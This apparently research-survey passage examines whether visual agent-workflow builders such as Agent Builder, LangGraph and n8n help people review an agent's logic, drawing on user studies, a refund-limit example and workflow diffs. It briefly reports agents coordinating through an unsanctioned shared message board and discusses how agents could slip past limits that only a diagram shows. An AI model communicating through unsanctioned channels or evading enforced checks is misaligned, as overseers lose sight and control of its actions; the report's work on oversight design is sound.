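The reply is right about some boxes and some questions. In the original workflow, a reviewer checking the $50 rule can ignore how well *classify* works, because even if it labels every message wrongly, the run still follows one of the four routes and large refunds still go to an employee. The accuracy of *classify* does matter to a reviewer who wants to know whether customers with complaints get a sensible answer. After the change to *check amount*, even the $50 rule depends on how accurately the model reads the message. A reviewer can therefore leave a box unexamined only if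 the property under review holds for every output the box might produce, or if there is good reason to trust the output.

Tests and stable behaviour can give people reason to trust an ordinary software component without seeing inside it. A model node is harder to trust this way than a database lookup, since its behaviour can change with the model's version even if nobody edits the workflow. Agent Builder also gives edges types, which help ensure that the next node receives, say, a number when it requires one, but can't show whether the number is correct.

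### An edge does not show a cause

An edge records intended order or data flow. It doesn't show that the first step affects the result of the second, though readers may assume it does. In the altered workflow, an edge still leads from *look up order* to *check amount*, but changing the amount in the order record would no longer change the result of the check. That result now depends on *classify*, which has no edge to *check amount*.

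*Toward Causal-Visual Programming* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding this missing information. A workflow's designer would draw an edge only where one step directly influences another, and the software would make the agent base each decision only on the steps with edges leading into it. For *check amount*, the designer could declare the order record as the only cause, and the software would ignore the amount in the customer's message.

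To test the principle, Xu and colleagues generated artificial data in which one variable caused the outcome and another was only correlated with it. In the test data, they reversed that correlation. The accuracy of a simple statistical model that used both variables fell from 93.8% in training to 70.0% in the test, while that of a model restricted to the true cause stayed at 94.4%. This shows the value of knowing the right cause, but the researchers had built the data and chosen the restricted model's variable themselves. The experiment included no language-model agent and no people drawing graphs, so it can't show whether people would identify causes correctly or whether an agent would keep to them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that accurate causal graphs of complex systems are difficult to draw by hand.

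### Limits on paper and limits in operation

A line in the diagram restricts an agent only if the software that runs the workflow enforces it. Otherwise, the diagram only shows what its designer expects the agent to do. In the original refund system, that software starts each step, so the model can't jump to *refund*, whatever a customer writes.

In LangGraph, LangChain's code library for building agents, the diagram can differ from the logic that runs. Nodes and edges are ordinary functions, according to LangChain's *Graph API*, and a node can use an instruction named Command to choose the next node during a run. In the example in LangChain's *How to combine control flow and state updates with Command*, node A passes control to B or C although the developer has added no edges between them. The diagram's lines from A come from an annotation in which the developer lists the nodes A can lead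 to, so any node left off the list has no line from A.

One suggestion in the forum thread *Visualizing graph when using Command object without edges* is to build a second, simplified graph just for documentation. That would bring back the separate flowchart, which programmers often forgot to update.

A diagram with the correct edges can also mislead, because it may not show whether a node follows one exit or several. LangChain warns that a node's fixed edges run even when the node uses `Command` to choose another destination. Suppose *check amount* has a fixed edge to *refund*, and its code sends large amounts to *approval*. The diagram shows the same two exits as the original, but a $480 request takes both, so the customer gets the money while the employee is still deciding whether to approve it.

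How much it matters who keeps track of the graph is clearer from an experiment by Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*. They turned the written policies of three simulated customer-service departments into workflow graphs. In one version, the agent received the graph in its prompt and had to follow it unaided. In another, a separate model tracked the agent's position in the graph and told it which step was missing. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four attempts:

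| Department | No graph | Graph in the prompt | Graph tracked from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 46% | 48% | 62% |
| Retail (40 tasks) | 57.5% | 35% | 72.5% |
| Telecom (40 tasks) | 25% | 32.5% | 67.5% |

Putting the graph in the prompt helped slightly in two departments but made results considerably worse in retail. The outside tracker helped in all three, but its enforcement was not strict. It blocked only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so an agent that immediately repeated the forbidden call would succeed. The tracker was also a language model, so it could misjudge whether the agent had completed a step.

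A stricter design puts the limit next to the action. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes a service agent with two safeguards. The agent prompts the model to reconsider before any irreversible action. A separate guard blocks an action that conflicts with the records, such as a refund by a method the customer isn't eligible for, even if the model still chooses that action after reconsidering.

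Workflow builders can show this kind of limit in the diagram. In Camunda, a tool can be a sequence of boxes that the model starts as a unit. The shop could make *refund* a sequence that starts with *look up order* and *check amount*, then refers large refunds to an employee. The model would supply only an order number, and the engine would run the steps. The agent could still choose when to start a refund, but it couldn't skip the check.

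This protects the shop only if every payment goes through the sequence and a reviewer also considers repeated calls. An agent that refunds the same $45 order ten times pays out $450 without any single refund exceeding the limit, so the sequence also needs to check for earlier refunds. Agents may also find routes that aren't in the diagram. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that coordinated through an unsanctioned shared message board.

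## Why are some companies withdrawing visual agent builders while others keep them?

OpenAI closed Agent Builder on November 30, 2026, less than 14 months after launching it. Flowise, an open-source builder, had closed that August, while n8n and Google continue to offer theirs. The companies mostly gave reasons related to how people build agents, and said little about how well anyone can check a diagram. But the closures affect reviewers, who now have to read program code or written instructions instead of diagrams.

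### The end of Agent Builder

OpenAI released Agent Builder as a beta on October 6, 2025. Besides Ramp's testimonial about product, legal and engineering staff, OpenAI published one from LY Corporation, a Japanese internet company. LY said its engineers and subject experts had worked together in one interface. It built and ran its first workflow in under two hours, a figure that, like Ramp's, measures speed.

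OpenAI announced the withdrawal of Agent Builder on June 3, 2026. It gave no reason on the launch page or in *Deprecations*, its list of products due to close. The same day, it announced the end of Evals, a service for testing models' answers, and of reusable prompts, which developers stored on its platform. Neither is a workflow canvas, so OpenAI may have been cutting back its hosted developer tools in general. It kept ChatKit, a chat window that developers could connect to an Agent Builder workflow, but they now have to host the workflow themselves.

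Customers had 180 days to move. In the forum thread *Deprecation notice* (2026), a developer who used the builder for several clients wrote that running the service independently would cost too much. Another had expected the closure because OpenAI had offered little support after the launch. The posts are mostly about hosting and cost and don't discuss whether colleagues could check the diagrams.

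OpenAI's *Migrate from Agent Builder* confirms the shutdown and recommends two replacements. One is the Agents SDK, a code library that developers use to write agents in Python or TypeScript and run them in their own applications. The other is Workspace Agents, a feature of ChatGPT's plans for organisations. According to OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*, the user describes a task that a team does often, and ChatGPT helps turn the description into an agent.

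### The end of Flowise

Flowise stopped development on July 27, archived its code on August 10 and ended support on August 31 (Flowise, 2026). Its team's stated reason was that developers were turning to coding agents for complex tasks. These agents, such as Claude Code, use a language model to write and edit software. The team added that the "typical rigid workflow low code approach" soon reached its limits as tasks became more complex.

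Flowise's change of owner may also have contributed. Workday (2025), which makes software for managing staff and finances, bought Flowise in August 2025. A month later, it announced a Flowise Agent Builder for its own platform. A company with a builder for its own customers has less reason to maintain a free public one. Flowise's team didn't mention Workday in its notice, so we can't tell how much the sale mattered.

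Teams that used Flowise can still run the editor and open their old diagrams, because its code remains public under a licence that lets anyone continue developing it. Agent Builder ran only on OpenAI's service. Teams could export their workflows as code before the deadline, but any team that missed it has to rebuild from notes. Anyone who relies on a diagram as a record for later reviewers therefore needs a copy they can read after the vendor's editor is gone.

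### Chase's argument that the middle is shrinking

The day after OpenAI launched Agent Builder, Harrison Chase, the head of LangChain, predicted trouble for visual agent builders. LangChain's users had often asked for one, and Chase (2025) explained in *Not Another Workflow Builder* why the company had never made it.

According to Chase, companies are short of engineers, and the people who know what an agent should do often can't program, so visual builders are meant to let them build it themselves. He thinks the builders fail because the average non-technical person still finds them hard to use, and because complicated tasks turn the canvas into a mess of nodes and edges.

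He then sorts tasks by complexity and recommends a different tool for each level. The examples from the refund shop are added here to show what the levels might mean:

| Complexity | Chase's recommendation | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Agent made from a prompt and tools, without code | Answering questions about deliveries |
| Medium | Visual workflow | The seven-box refund system |
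| High | Workflow written in code | Refunds in twelve countries, with tax rules and fraud checks |

Chase expects that few tasks will eventually fall in the middle row, too hard for a simple agent but too easy to justify code. As models improve, simple agents will handle more tasks reliably, and anyone who can write a prompt can make one. Models are also getting better at writing code, so people who can't program will be able to have complex workflows written for them.

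Chase has a commercial interest in this conclusion. He recommends LangGraph, LangChain's own library, for the complex tasks, and the article ends with an advertisement for LangSmith, LangChain's product for debugging agents. But LangChain also benefits from visual builders, because according to him Langflow, Flowise and n8n built on its software. He objects to making another visual builder, but he concedes that several existing ones "solve a real problem that exists today" and that many have found a market.

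He offers no user tests or sales figures. Later events fit his argument fairly well. OpenAI's two replacements match the top and bottom rows of his table, and Flowise's team gave almost the same reason he did for complex tasks moving to code. But n8n, which he also listed among the successes, has kept growing.

Chase ranks tasks by complexity and overlooks how much harm a mistake could do. A shop's rule that an employee must approve refunds above $50 is very simple, but it needs strict enforcement because it controls money. If simple tasks go to agents made of a prompt and tools, the rule may end up as a sentence in the prompt that the model can ignore. Chase could reply that models will follow such sentences reliably enough. However, a shop might accept occasional wrong answers about deliveries but not occasional unauthorised payments.

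His argument is also about building, so it could be right even if diagrams were excellent for review. Code generation saves time writing a program, but somebody still has to read the result. If a coding agent produces 2,000 lines in a few minutes for a manager who can't program, the manager may need a readable summary more than before. The summary could be a diagram drawn from the code, as Haibt's flowcharts were, although a large program would still produce a large diagram.

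### Why n8n and Google keep the canvas

Jan Oberhauser, n8n's founder, compares AI models to an engine and says his company is building the rest of the car and the roads. *It can literally kill your company* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes n8n as a layer that joins language models, ordinary code and human sign-off in one workflow. On this view, a business needs a model for some steps and fixed rules for others, and a canvas is a convenient place to combine them.

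n8n gave a concrete example when it added a node for a model that sorts messages into categories. According to n8n's *Changelog*, the model suits decisions about unstructured text, such as whether an email is a complaint, but an ordinary If node is still the right tool for a rule such as "amount > 10000". The shop's $50 limit is the same kind of rule. Nobody gains anything from having a language model decide whether $480 is more than $50.

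In September 2026, n8n also added agents that users set up with written instructions. n8n's *Build and manage agents* recommends them for work too open-ended for a fixed workflow. An agent can call a workflow as a tool, and the workflow then runs the steps its author built, using its own access rights. This means an agent could add a note to a customer database without having permission to write to that database directly. The agents are a preview, and n8n warns that they can make mistakes and advises users to require approval for tools that change data.

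By adding them, n8n partly accepts Chase's point about simple agents, but it doesn't treat them as a replacement for the canvas. OpenAI's migration guide somewhat supports n8n's position. It warns that workflows with "strong determinism at their core", which must follow the same steps in the same order, may not migrate faithfully to a Workspace Agent. The guide offers code as the alternative.

Google Cloud makes a similar case for its Workflow Builder. It suggests using workflows to send sales leads to different teams by region and budget, or to have a model draft a report that a person must approve before publication. Users can create an agent by describing it or by using the visual editor. According to Google Cloud's *Chat agent overview*, the editor's designer mode shows a chat beside a diagram of the agent's workflow and control logic, and the diagram changes as users type. Administrators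 also limit which tools and data an employee's agent can use, so part of the control lies outside the diagram.

This combination suggests that people don't have to choose between prose and diagrams. A person could describe the refund system in a paragraph, let the software draw the seven boxes, and then check the drawing against what they meant. That check works only if the software runs the drawn steps, because the agent could still pay before it asks if the drawing only illustrates the instructions.

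The vendors' decisions also suit their businesses. OpenAI charged Agent Builder users its standard model prices, so it can earn money from an agent whether the customer draws it, codes it or describes it. n8n makes no models and sells software that connects other companies' models to other software, so removing the canvas would mean giving up much of its product.

n8n has kept its visual builder, and the product has sold well. In May 2026 the business-software company SAP invested in n8n at a valuation of $5.2 billion, more than double its valuation less than a year earlier, and agreed to build n8n's canvas into SAP's own agent-building product. In announcing the deal, n8n (2026) reported 1.7 million monthly developers and more than 1,400 enterprise customers. It also called the platform "auditable", but gave no figures on what auditors had found with it.

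As with flowcharts and Prograph, a visual agent builder's commercial success or failure is weak evidence of whether people can review its logic. A builder can sell well because it connects to many other services, or close because its owner prefers to sell another product. To learn whether the canvas helped reviewers, a company would have to put the same faults in a diagram, in code and in written instructions, and count how many its staff found in each.

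### What reviewers read after the move

The clearest effect of Agent Builder's closure is that its customers' reviewers have different material in front of them. A team that chose the Agents SDK now reviews a program. In simplified form, the shop's refund rule might become:

```python
order = look_up_order(message.order_number)
if order.amount <= 50 or employee_accepts(order):
    refund(order.amount)
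```

A programmer may find this easier to check than the canvas. The condition is next to the payment, and both use `order.amount`. If someone changed the condition to `message.amount`, a reader could see the mismatch within two lines, whereas on the canvas it was in the settings of two separate boxes. A real program would be longer and might spread these lines over several files, but programmers can search the text and compare versions with the tools they already use. A lawyer might understand three lines like these, but probably not the rest of the program.

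A team that chose Workspace Agents reviews prose, such as "Look up the order first. Pay refunds of up to $50. For larger ones, ask an employee and wait for the answer." The lawyer can now read the whole rule and suggest better wording. But the rule holds only if the model follows the instructions, and the lawyer can't tell from reading them how often it will.

| Version | Main thing to read | Readers it suits | What enforces the $50 limit |
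|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Builder | Boxes, lines and settings | People who know the notation | The software that runs the graph |
| Agents SDK | Python or TypeScript | Programmers | The program, if the rule is in the code |
| Workspace Agents | Written instructions, tools and permissions | Most staff | The model, plus any required permission |

The permissions can enforce some limits that the written instructions can't. ITPro's *Four things you need to know about OpenAI's new workspace agents* reports that a company can require an agent to ask permission before sensitive steps, such as sending an email or editing a spreadsheet. If the shop required permission for every refund, the limit would no longer depend on the model following its instructions. But an employee would also have to approve a $12 refund, which the original workflow paid automatically.

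Moving a workflow to a new product can introduce faults. To make a Workspace Agent from an old workflow, OpenAI tells users to paste the exported code into ChatGPT and ask it to convert the workflow into an agent. By then the diagram has been translated twice, first into code and then into instructions. In an earlier version of the guide, OpenAI warned that the process doesn't convert the graph or guarantee that every behaviour stays the same. It now advises teams without an export to write down what each branch should do, including what happens when a tool fails or a person declines an action. That description would help any reviewer, and writing it would have exposed the missing route for an order number that doesn't exist.

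Teams also need their old tests to compare the two versions, and the code export left those out. Infobae's *OpenAI cerrará el 30 de noviembre Agent Builder* (2026) reports a developer's advice to copy test cases from Evals separately, because Evals was closing the same day. A team that saved only the code lost both the diagram of what the system should do and the test cases for checking whether its replacement did it.

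A reviewer also learns less from testing the new agent than from testing the workflow. In the original refund system, the reviewer can read the condition and see that every order above $50 goes to an employee. Suppose the replacement agent pays 1 in 50 large refunds without asking an employee, and that these errors are independent. A tester who tries 20 large requests has about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of seeing no errors, and would need about 150 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

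## Does drawing a language model's steps as a graph help people find its mistakes?

In a 2025 experiment, people found more mistakes in a language model's reasoning with an interactive graph than with ordinary text, but interactive text without a graph produced more than half of that gain. The older experiments on diagrams used programs without a language model, while newer ones ask people to check steps that a model wrote out, which is closer to examining an agent's trace.

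### Four ways to show the same solution

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked students to check solutions to grade-school maths problems. One problem was to find the area, in square feet, of a bathroom ten 6-inch tiles wide and twenty long. A correct solution converts the sides to 5 and 10 feet and multiplies them to get 50.

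Each solution had four to seven steps. Each wrong one contained a planted error of one of nine kinds, such as a miscalculation, a missing step or a faulty unit conversion. For example, a wrong solution to the bathroom problem might multiply 60 inches by 120 inches and label the result as square feet.

A language model turned every solution into four web pages with the same content:

- **Ordinary text** gives the steps as paragraphs.
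- **Interactive text** shows one step at a time, with buttons to move forward and back. The problem and a summary of its numbers stay on the left, and each quantity has its own colour.
- **The interactive program** has the same summary and colours, but its steps are lines of simplified code, beside a panel of current values.
- **The interactive graph** also keeps the summary, colours and buttons. Its boxes are quantities, its lines are the operations that connect them, and a written explanation appears underneath.

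Zhou and colleagues recruited 129 undergraduates at two American universities and randomly assigned each to one format. They dropped four students whose average time per solution was under 20 seconds or over 400. Each student checked ten solutions without a time limit. One solution was correct, and each of the other nine had a different kind of error. Students also had to name the faulty step in any solution they thought was wrong.

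| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Mean time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |
| Interactive program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |

Verdicts are a poor measure here because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than the average of any group. Identifying the faulty step is a better test because a student who guessed would usually pick the wrong step.

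### How much of the gain comes from the graph?

The graph group's verdicts were correct 12.1 percentage points more often than the ordinary text group's. Interactive text accounts for 7.1 of those points and the graph for the other 5.0. For faulty steps, the gain was 19.1 points, 13.2 with interactive text and another 5.9 with the graph.

All three interactive formats beat ordinary text on both measures, and the differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For verdicts, the p-values were 0.003 for the graph, 0.023 for the program and 0.047 for interactive text. The three interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another. For faulty steps, Zhou and colleagues report only the comparisons with ordinary text.

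The 5.0-point difference between interactive text and the graph is half a solution per student. If the groups were about equal in size and answers were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 11 points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because students differ in how well they check maths. The graph may well help, but this experiment is too small to show that it beats interactive text.

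No two formats differed significantly in time. The paper gives the same overall test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for verdicts, faulty steps and times. Three measures would almost never produce identical values, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. The comparisons between pairs of formats for verdicts and faulty steps have their own test results and don't depend on that figure.

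The experiment did not include a plain graph without buttons, colours or a summary, so we can't tell whether drawing the steps would help by itself. It also introduced the interactive features together, so any one of them might explain most of the gain over ordinary text.

Students rated the graph highest for satisfaction and the program highest for engagement, but they most wanted to use interactive text for studying maths.

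### ReasonDiag and longer reasoning

Models often write far more than seven steps. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a tool for examining written reasoning that runs from dozens of steps to more than a hundred. The tool shows two diagrams beside the original text.

The first is an arc diagram, which shows each step as a small circle on a horizontal line. Red arcs lead from a faulty step to later steps that rely on it, and grey arcs lead back from an expression of doubt to the steps it concerns. The second diagram groups the steps under short summaries and draws lines from each premise to the conclusions that use it. Clicking a suspected error shows why the software flagged it.

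To find these errors, a language model splits the reasoning into sentences, picks out those that can be checked, and lists the earlier sentences each one depends on. The software then searches the web for evidence on each factual claim and flags the claim if the sources conflict or it finds none. Flagging in both cases catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. For logical claims, the software translates the sentences into formal logic and uses a solver, a program that tests whether the conclusion follows from its premises.

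Chen and colleagues tested ReasonDiag's error detector on 13 pieces of reasoning with 1,171 checkable sentences that people had already labelled. On average, it caught 80.1% of the errors, but only 30.6% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 with a simpler prompt caught 65.8% of the errors, and 43.2% of its flags were correct. In the worst case, ReasonDiag caught every error, but only about one in twenty of its flags was correct.

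A person therefore has to sort the real errors from the false alarms, and the diagrams may help. About 44% of the false alarms occurred because the software misjudged an earlier step and then flagged the steps that depended on it. A user who follows the red lines back to that first step can dismiss the whole group.

Chen and colleagues then interviewed 16 people, most from fields outside computing, after each had used the tool on two examples. A maths student started at the wrong final answer of a 97-step calculation and followed the red lines back to the original mistake, where the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. Safety reviewers usually ask this kind of question, which starts with a result and looks for its cause.

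Participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps, but 5.44 for showing clearly how errors spread. One complained that when many lines cross, "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which". This fits Purchase's finding that line crossings make graphs harder to read.

These interviews can show that people understood the tool, liked it and struggled with its busier diagrams, but not that the graphs helped them find more errors. Nobody checked the same reasoning as plain text, and Chen and colleagues don't report how many errors participants found or missed. Any benefit may also have come mostly from the red marks, so plain text with the same sentences marked in red might have helped just as much.

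### Preference and ease of building

Studies of agent workflows have often measured how easily people build them or which tool they prefer. Hao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *FLOWFORGE*, compared their own visual builder with LangGraph Studio, a visual tool for building, running and replaying LangGraph workflows. Nine people familiar with multi-agent systems used both tools to build a workflow that writes the script for a 25-second video about a research paper.

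Participants took an average of 9.9 minutes to create and run a first workflow in FlowForge, compared with 18.0 minutes in LangGraph Studio. Two people never finished one in LangGraph Studio, and Hao and colleagues counted them as taking the full 25 minutes allowed. The difference is large, but the paper misreports the t-value as −8.1, which is the difference in minutes and doesn't match the p-value of 0.003 beside it.

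Both tools are visual, so the study doesn't compare a diagram with text. FlowForge also uses a language model to draft workflows from a task description, which may explain much of the time saved.

Participants built more elaborate workflows in FlowForge than in LangGraph Studio. In LangGraph Studio, they gave every one of their 22 subtasks to a single agent, while in FlowForge they used groups of agents that criticise, supervise or debate with one another in 27 of 35 cases. These groups may improve the script, but they also give a reviewer more to check, so a tool that simplifies building workflows could make them harder to review.

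*AgentSPEX* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of which of two notations people preferred. One was AgentSPEX, a language for writing a workflow as an indented list of labelled steps, with the instructions to the model in plain English. The other was LangGraph's Python. The 23 participants, most of whom had programmed before, saw the same behaviour written in each, with the names of both hidden.

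Survey participants generally found AgentSPEX easier to read and to start with, but most would have chosen LangGraph for a complex workflow. Wang and colleagues give no vote counts. They asked participants what task the two workflows performed, which would have tested understanding, but they don't report the answers. AgentSPEX has a visual editor, but nothing in their account suggests that participants saw it.

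Ratings of tools that draw an agent's run have similar limits. In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026), 18 of 20 participants called the flow diagrams extremely helpful or essential. In *Graph of Trace* (2026), experts gave a live graph of a scientific agent's work 4.43 for interpretability. Raw logs and code scored 2.51, but for usability, so the two scores can't be compared directly. In one test case, 2 of the graph's 32 lines were inaccurate, and neither score measures whether the experts would have noticed.

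High ratings can also go with poor results, as they did for Ritschel's non-programmers.

### Studies in which people looked for faults

A few studies did ask people to diagnose agents. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people with experience of coding agents answered questions about parts of ten real sessions. They took an average of 44.0 seconds per question with a purpose-built visual display and 99.7 seconds with a coding tool's ordinary terminal output. This difference is much larger than the one among Zhou's students, but better-organised text might have narrowed it.

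Raw logs are a weak baseline for comparison because they are so long. The average run in the collection used for *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) has 35,664 lines, while its graph has about 35 nodes. Each node replaces about 1,000 lines, so the graph is far easier to survey but omits nearly all the detail. The tool's developers describe their evidence that it helps with diagnosis as preliminary.

In *XAgen* (2025), participants looked for failures in workflows with several agents and then edited the configuration. They used either logs and a monitoring website, or a tool that combined a flowchart with a language model that judged which agent was at fault. Participants said the flowchart helped them understand the workflow, but some copied the judge's explanations into their revised prompts. Because the tool included both the flowchart and the judge, the study can't show how much each helped.

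*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) also can't isolate the effect of the diagram. Six people summarised the errors in two failed runs, one with the full tool and one with a reduced version that lacked both the overview diagram and the ability to rewind and edit the agents' messages.

The closest test of how well people find faults in a visual workflow concerns image generation. In *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong*, Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied ComfyUI, an editor in which people connect boxes to build image-generating programs. The faults were mismatches that the editor accepts, such as a component made for one family of image models attached to one made for another. Ten people located 35.0% of the faults without help and 87.5% with an automatic report of incompatible parts. They chose a valid repair 30.0% of the time without the report and 62.5%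 with it.

The 35.0% figure suggests that drawing steps on a canvas doesn't necessarily make faults easy to spot. But these faults depended on technical facts that the boxes' labels left out, and a lawyer checking a refund limit would look for something different. Ma and colleagues also had no comparison group that read code or prose, and people might have found even fewer faults that way.

| Study | People | What they compared | What it measured |
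|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 125 | Graph, program, interactive text, ordinary text | Detection of planted errors |
| Chen and colleagues | 16 | Nothing | Ratings |
| Hao and colleagues | 9 | Two visual builders | Building time, ratings |
| Wang and colleagues | 23 | Two written notations | Preference |
| *From Watching to Steering* | 20 | Visual display, terminal output | Accuracy and speed of answers |
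| Ma and colleagues | 10 | Canvas with and without an error report | Location and repair of faults |

### Why results on short solutions may not carry over

The graphs in Zhou's experiment contained the whole solution, so a student could find every planted error without opening a settings pane. The refund system's canvas, by contrast, does not show the limit in *check amount* or the source of the amount in *refund*. A graph might help people check the logic it shows but give them false confidence about the rest.

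A maths solution also follows a single route, whereas a workflow has branches. The mistake may be on a branch that few customers reach, or the workflow may lack a branch it needs, such as one for an order number that doesn't exist.

The problems were meant for children, so the students could work out the right answers themselves. Zhou and colleagues rightly reply that checking a solution is a different task from solving a problem, much as reviewing code differs from writing it. But a student who already has the answer 50 knows that a solution ending in 7,200 is wrong before looking for the error. Someone reviewing an agent often has no answer to compare against, because the right action depends on the shop's policy and on a message nobody has sent yet.

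A graph of an agent's steps can easily leave out mistakes in how the agent uses tools. Tang and colleagues note that an agent may choose the right tool but give it the wrong input, or find the right information and pass it to the wrong step. If the refund agent looks up one order and then refunds another, a graph of its run still shows a lookup followed by a refund.

Repeating a step also matters when it has lasting effects, whereas copying out a line of arithmetic twice does no harm. If the *refund* step pays the customer, receives no confirmation and runs again, the customer gets the money twice, even though each attempt looks correct.

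Finally, nine out of ten solutions in the experiment were wrong, whereas most workflows that reach a reviewer will presumably be sound in most respects. People who rarely find a fault may stop looking carefully. Each student also saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often a format leads people to reject correct solutions.

### The missing experiment

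A search found no experiment that plants faults in an agent workflow and compares how well people find them on a canvas, in code and in prose, though one may exist. Such a test would need several workflows of different sizes, each in all three forms. The prose would have to describe the steps that the software enforces, because if it served as instructions to an agent, the versions would differ in behaviour as well as in notation. AgentSPEX's editor could supply part of the material, since it shows a workflow as a flowchart and as structured text and keeps the two in sync.

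Researchers would plant one fault in half of the workflows and leave the rest sound. They would also run each faulty version to confirm that the fault changes what happens. For the refund system, the faults might include these:

| Planted fault | Where it appears on the canvas | Where it appears in code |
|---|---|---|
| No route for an unknown order number | A missing line | A missing branch |
| Large refunds can skip the employee | An extra line | A wrong or missing condition |
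| The limit is $500 instead of $50 | Settings of one box | One line |
| The check and the payment use different amounts | Settings of two boxes | Two lines, perhaps next to each other |
| A failed confirmation leads to a second payment | Settings of one box | The code that handles errors |
| The prompt labels complaints as refund requests | Settings of one box | The text of the prompt |

The participants should include programmers and the people vendors hope will read the canvas, such as lawyers and managers. Everyone would get equal training in each form. Because individuals differ so much, each person should review all three forms, with a different workflow each time and in varying order. Reviewers would have a fixed time to decide whether the workflow is safe to use, mark any fault and describe a customer message that would trigger it. Nobody would tell them where to look or whether there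 is a fault.

The main results would be the share of faults people locate and the share of sound workflows they wrongly reject. Both are needed because a reviewer could avoid approving any faulty workflow by rejecting every workflow. Researchers should record confidence and preference separately, to see whether people find the most faults in the form they like best.

All three forms should offer comparable search, colours and highlighting. Some participants should also see versions without these aids, including a plain diagram, to separate the effect of the drawing from that of the editor's features.

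The test would need almost 900 answers for each form to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 80.6% and 85.6%. That is nearly three times as many as Zhou and colleagues had. If each person reviewed four workflows in each form, the test would need about 220 people. Detecting a difference as large as the one Ma and colleagues found would take far fewer people.

Researchers should also compare canvas and code separately for each kind of fault, because an overall average could hide differences between them. If the match-mismatch hypothesis holds, people should find a missing route more easily on the canvas and mismatched amounts more easily in code.

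## Can a reviewer see what changed in a workflow and what happened in a run?

People who review ordinary programs seldom reread the whole program after each edit. They read a comparison, or diff, of the old and new versions. The software that makes it looks for the longest series of lines that both versions share in the same order, then marks every other line as removed (−) or added (+). If someone raises the shop's limit from $50 to $500 in the Python version of the refund rule, a colleague sees this:

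```diff
 order = look_up_order(message.order_number)
-if order.amount <= 50 or employee_accepts(order):
+if order.amount <= 500 or employee_accepts(order):
     refund(order.amount)
```

The colleague can find the extra zero quickly even if the program has thousands of lines.

### Why this works badly on a canvas

A workflow's file is also text, but it mixes the logic with the layout. Suppose someone raises the limit and also drags *check amount* and *approval* aside to tidy the canvas. In simplified form, the comparison might contain:

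```diff
   "id": "check_amount",
-  "condition": "amount <= 50",
-  "x": 640,
-  "y": 210
+  "condition": "amount <= 500",
+  "x": 880,
+  "y": 300
   ...
   "id": "approval",
-  "x": 880,
-  "y": 330
+  "x": 1120,
+  "y": 420
```

Moving two boxes altered four lines, and raising the limit altered one. In a large workflow, a reviewer may have to read past hundreds of coordinates to find the line that changes what the workflow does. An n8n user complains in the forum post *I built a free visual diff tool for n8n workflows* that 480 lines of a 500-line comparison are "position shifts and internal IDs". He was promoting his own tool and did not measure this, so the figure is only an illustration.

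### Comparing boxes instead of lines

A better method is to compare the two versions as graphs. The software matches boxes by their identifiers and edges by the boxes they join. It then lists what someone added, deleted or edited, and ignores the coordinates. The change above becomes one entry showing that the condition in *check amount* went from `amount <= 50` to `amount <= 500`.

This method also reveals the edit that made *check amount* use the amount from the customer's message but left the refund diagram looking identical. The list would show the old and new sources of the amount. But it would include only *check amount*, and the fault comes from a mismatch with *refund*, which nobody edited. The reviewer would still have to think of opening *refund* to find the fault.

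In n8n, the position of a box can decide which branch runs first, so a comparison that ignores layout changes could miss a change in behaviour.

Makers of older visual languages have offered tools that compare two versions of a diagram for years. MathWorks' tool for Simulink lists the changed blocks, highlights them in both diagrams and hides changes in position by default. LabVIEW's tool lets users exclude cosmetic changes.

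Hirzel recommends another remedy, which is to put a text language behind the canvas. If the builder saved the refund rule as a line of structured text and kept the coordinates in a separate file, ordinary comparison tools would work again. AgentSPEX already has much of what this requires, since it keeps its text and flowchart synchronised.

### An experiment with earlier versions

LabVIEW programmers made fewer mistakes when they could see an earlier version of a diagram beside the current one. The study, *Yestercode* (Henley and Fleming, 2016), began with interviews of 54 engineers and managers at National Instruments, which makes LabVIEW. Participants often said that they or their customers tried hard to avoid modifying existing programs, and some preferred to rebuild them from scratch.

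The researchers then watched six LabVIEW users make changes. All six introduced at least one bug while reconnecting wires, and four gave up on a change they found too difficult. They kept forgetting what a wire had carried, so they repeatedly undid and redid their work or took screenshots.

The Yestercode extension saves a version after every edit, except edits that only move something. Users drag a slider to see an earlier version next to the current diagram. Purple marks show which boxes and wires have since been changed or deleted.

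To test Yestercode, Henley and Fleming asked 14 professional LabVIEW programmers to make six changes to a calculator program, three with the tool and three without. Half of the programmers used the tool first. Each change reorganised the program without altering what it did, for example by moving part of a diagram into a subflow.

| Measure | Standard LabVIEW | With Yestercode | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
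| Tasks in which anyone introduced a bug | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | Fewer bugs overall (p < 0.05) |
| Time | Similar | Similar | Not significant |
| Mental effort, as rated by participants | Higher on every task | Lower on every task | Significant (p < 0.01) |

On the task that produced the most bugs, people without Yestercode took 92% longer. Henley and Fleming also report that mental effort on this task was seven times higher without the tool. But the effort scale ran from 1 to 7 and none of the plotted averages exceeds 4, so this can only be right if it compares how far the averages are above 1.

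Several participants used Yestercode to check their finished work, and one found that several of her wires were wrong. Another spent nearly a minute checking but missed two wires he had swapped.

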